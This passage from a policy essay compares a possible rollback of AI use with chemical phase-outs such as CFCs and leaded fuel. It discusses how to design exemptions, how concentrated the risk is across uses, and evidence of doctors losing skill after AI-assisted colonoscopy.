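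Leaded aviation fuel had a milder form of this problem, since a minority of aircraft may burn up to 70 percent of the fuel. Regulators could at least measure that share in gallons, but nobody has measured how risk is distributed across uses of AI. The 60 percent in the example is made up.

How harm is distributed across uses must also depend on the kind of harm. The risk of a sudden catastrophe is probably concentrated in a small group of uses. One candidate is using AI to develop better AI, which happens inside a few companies. Reason cites an estimate by the nonprofit evaluator METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. A company could plausibly call such work essential to national defence or to making AI safe.

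A slow loss of human influence would be spread more widely, across millions of jobs and many public offices, so ending 95 percent of uses could remove far more than 40 percent of the danger. Exemptions for the state would still be a weak point, because a government that runs its army and administration on AI needs its citizens less, whether or not private offices use it.

### What an exempt use keeps in place

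The Montreal Protocol could work by banning production because chemical stocks get used up. Owners of halon could keep filling fire extinguishers from their reserves, but every fire left them with less. AI models don't run out, so a ban that only stopped companies from building new ones would leave every current use untouched. A copy kept for an exempt hospital could also serve a million other users if somebody supplied the chips to run it.

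An exemption also keeps engineers employed, data centres running and security staff familiar with the software. To return from 5 percent of its former output to full production, the CFC industry would have had to rebuild most of its factories and find customers whose equipment still used CFCs. An AI company would only have to copy its model and rent more chips, some of which might have been doing other computing work.

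The incentive to return to AI would also last. A refrigerator factory that had paid to convert from CFCs had little reason to convert back, but an employer who replaced software with people would pay their wages every month and could calculate how much the software would save. A rollback would therefore need enforcement long after the changeover. That enforcement would probably have to focus on chips, the scarce physical part of the system, whose computing capacity is the closest equivalent to tonnes of CFCs.

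Easy re-expansion has benefits as well as drawbacks. South Africa's quick return to DDT very likely saved lives. If a health service gave up AI and found that more patients were dying, it could reverse the decision even faster. Governments might also be more willing to attempt a rollback if they knew they could undo it.

### When the substitute is a person's skill

Most chemical substitutes improved while the exemptions ran, as CFC-free inhalers did. Where the alternative to AI is a person working unaided, the substitute may get worse during an exemption because people practise less.

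Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for a loss of skill among doctors who had used AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

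The study took place at four centres in Poland between September 2021 and March 2022, according to Reiss's *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then randomly assigned examinations to be done with or without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

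| Period and method | Patients | Patients with an adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After, without AI | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), HMP Global Learning Network reports. Had it stayed at 28.4 percent, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients. The decline remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Marcin Romańczyk, who led the work with Krzysztof Budzyń, told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him, and he suggested that overreliance on AI was part of the cause.

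The random assignment does not settle the question, because it began only after AI was introduced, and the main comparison is between the periods before and after. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that other factors might have influenced the findings. Workload is an obvious possibility, because the study counted 795 colonoscopies in the first three months and 1,382 in the second three, and busier doctors may search less carefully.

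The last row of the table is also a reason to doubt that the doctors simply lost skill. Even with AI, they found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had without it a few months earlier. In trials, such software has generally raised detection, so something besides reliance on AI probably changed between the periods, perhaps the workload or the mix of patients. Three months is also a short time for a doctor who has done thousands of examinations to lose much ability. The doctors may instead have paid less attention, which would be easier to reverse.

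The study makes some loss of unaided performance plausible, but it does not show how large the loss is or how long it lasts. The danger may be greater later, when hospitals employ doctors who learned the procedure with AI from the start and have no earlier skill to recover.

This would make the necessity test for exemptions partly self-fulfilling. A hospital would ask to keep AI because its staff do worse without it, and each further year of use would increase that difference. An expert panel that compared only current performance with and without AI would renew the exemption indefinitely.

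Aviation has dealt with a similar problem for years. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of automatic systems could weaken their ability to recover an aircraft in trouble. Airlines kept the autopilot but had to accept some less efficient flying so that pilots could substitute for it when it failed.

### Why a rollback could be easier than a chemical phase-out

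Essential work may not need the strongest AI. The polyp detector in the Polish study recognises one kind of image and takes a tiny fraction of 10^25 operations to train. A government could withdraw large general-purpose models and leave thousands of such tools in service. American legislators already make similar distinctions, as in a chatbot bill from the Office of Sen. Blackburn that excludes software that can only give limited replies within a narrow, specified purpose. If many hospitals and power companies could manage with narrow tools, health and infrastructure would need few exemptions, and the prediction that exemptions will concentrate there would be largely wrong.

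Nearly all the American aircraft that could use unleaded fuel still burn leaded fuel. Users who could work with a narrow AI model may likewise keep a general one for convenience unless they have to justify it. In defence and cybersecurity, a weaker model could be useless against an opponent with a stronger one.

Users can change AI suppliers much more easily than they could with most chemicals, as the Pentagon did when it replaced Claude. With several models available, a government could impose strict safety conditions on exempt uses without fearing the loss of any one supplier. Switching would leave the user just as dependent on AI, so it helps more against a dangerous product than against the slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

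Software is also faster to withdraw than engines or drugs. The Pentagon needed only about seven months. But if no other model is allowed to replace the old one, the organisation must also hire and train people and rebuild its procedures, which could take many years in medicine or intelligence work. No case here shows how fast a large institution can do that.

The argument that a rollback would be easy is therefore strongest for routine tasks that people still know how to do or that a narrow program can handle, and weakest where users face an adapting opponent and have already let their own skills decline.

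### An exemption suited to AI

The chemical cases favour the Montreal model of outside approval, limited quantities and regular renewal. AI would need some additional rules.

| Rule | Problem it addresses | Case behind it |
|---|---|---|
| An independent body decides, with security clearance where necessary | Users judge their own needs generously | CFC inhalers; amalgam in Sweden |
| The applicant shows that neither people nor a weaker model can do the job well enough | Users keep more AI than they need | Lower-lead aviation fuel |
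| Each permit states a limit on computing capacity and an end date | Exempt use grows or continues by default | Quarantine use of methyl bromide |
| The riskiest uses meet the strictest safety conditions | A few uses may hold most of the risk | No close chemical parallel |
| Staff regularly do the work without AI, and the user reports the results | The human substitute decays | Colonoscopy; manual flying |
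| Organisations list the AI in their products before the ban begins | Requests arrive late | UV-328 in aircraft; Claude in contractors' software |

Independent approval would be hardest to arrange for secret uses, though not impossible. A special American court has reviewed classified surveillance requests since 1978. It has rarely refused one outright, so a judge alone may do little to restrain a security agency. The chemical panels had technical experts who could judge whether a substitute worked, and an AI panel would need people who could test a smaller model on the actual task.

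The body should also be able to move an end date when a substitute is late, as with Primatene Mist, or stops working, as with South Africa's replacement for DDT. The EU's 24-hour rule for police is a workable model for emergencies, since it lets them act first and requires them to stop if the judge disagrees.

All this would take money and time. A small clinic could hardly prepare the kind of file that inhaler companies sent to the Montreal panel, so one application might have to cover a whole class of clinics, as the laboratory exemption for CFCs covered all countries at once. A shared application seems acceptable for low-risk uses, but it would be a poor way to approve AI in weapons or power grids.

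### What would show the predictions wrong

The best test would be a law that withdrew general-purpose AI from most uses. The prediction that exemptions will go mostly to defence, health, infrastructure and cybersecurity would be wrong if more than half of the exempt computing capacity went to other users, or if the law worked for several years without exemptions for those four fields.

The prediction about exemptions that users judge for themselves would be wrong if, after about ten years, those exemptions had shrunk as much as the ones an outside body had to renew. The EU's yearly totals for police face recognition may give an earlier hint. If use grows steadily even though judges approve each case, outside approval restrains AI users less than it restrained inhaler makers.

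If an important supplier left the exempt market and legislators allowed it, as governments have so far done with methyl bromide, that would count against the prediction about supply.

The differences between AI and chemicals also need testing. Incident records that included usage figures for each kind of system could show whether harm is concentrated in a few uses or spread fairly evenly. If it is spread evenly, ending 95 percent of uses would do nearly as much good as it does for a chemical. Colonoscopy centres could repeat the Polish comparison with a constant workload, then take the AI away and follow the same doctors for a year. If their detection rates recovered within weeks, the loss of human skill would be a much smaller obstacle to a rollback.
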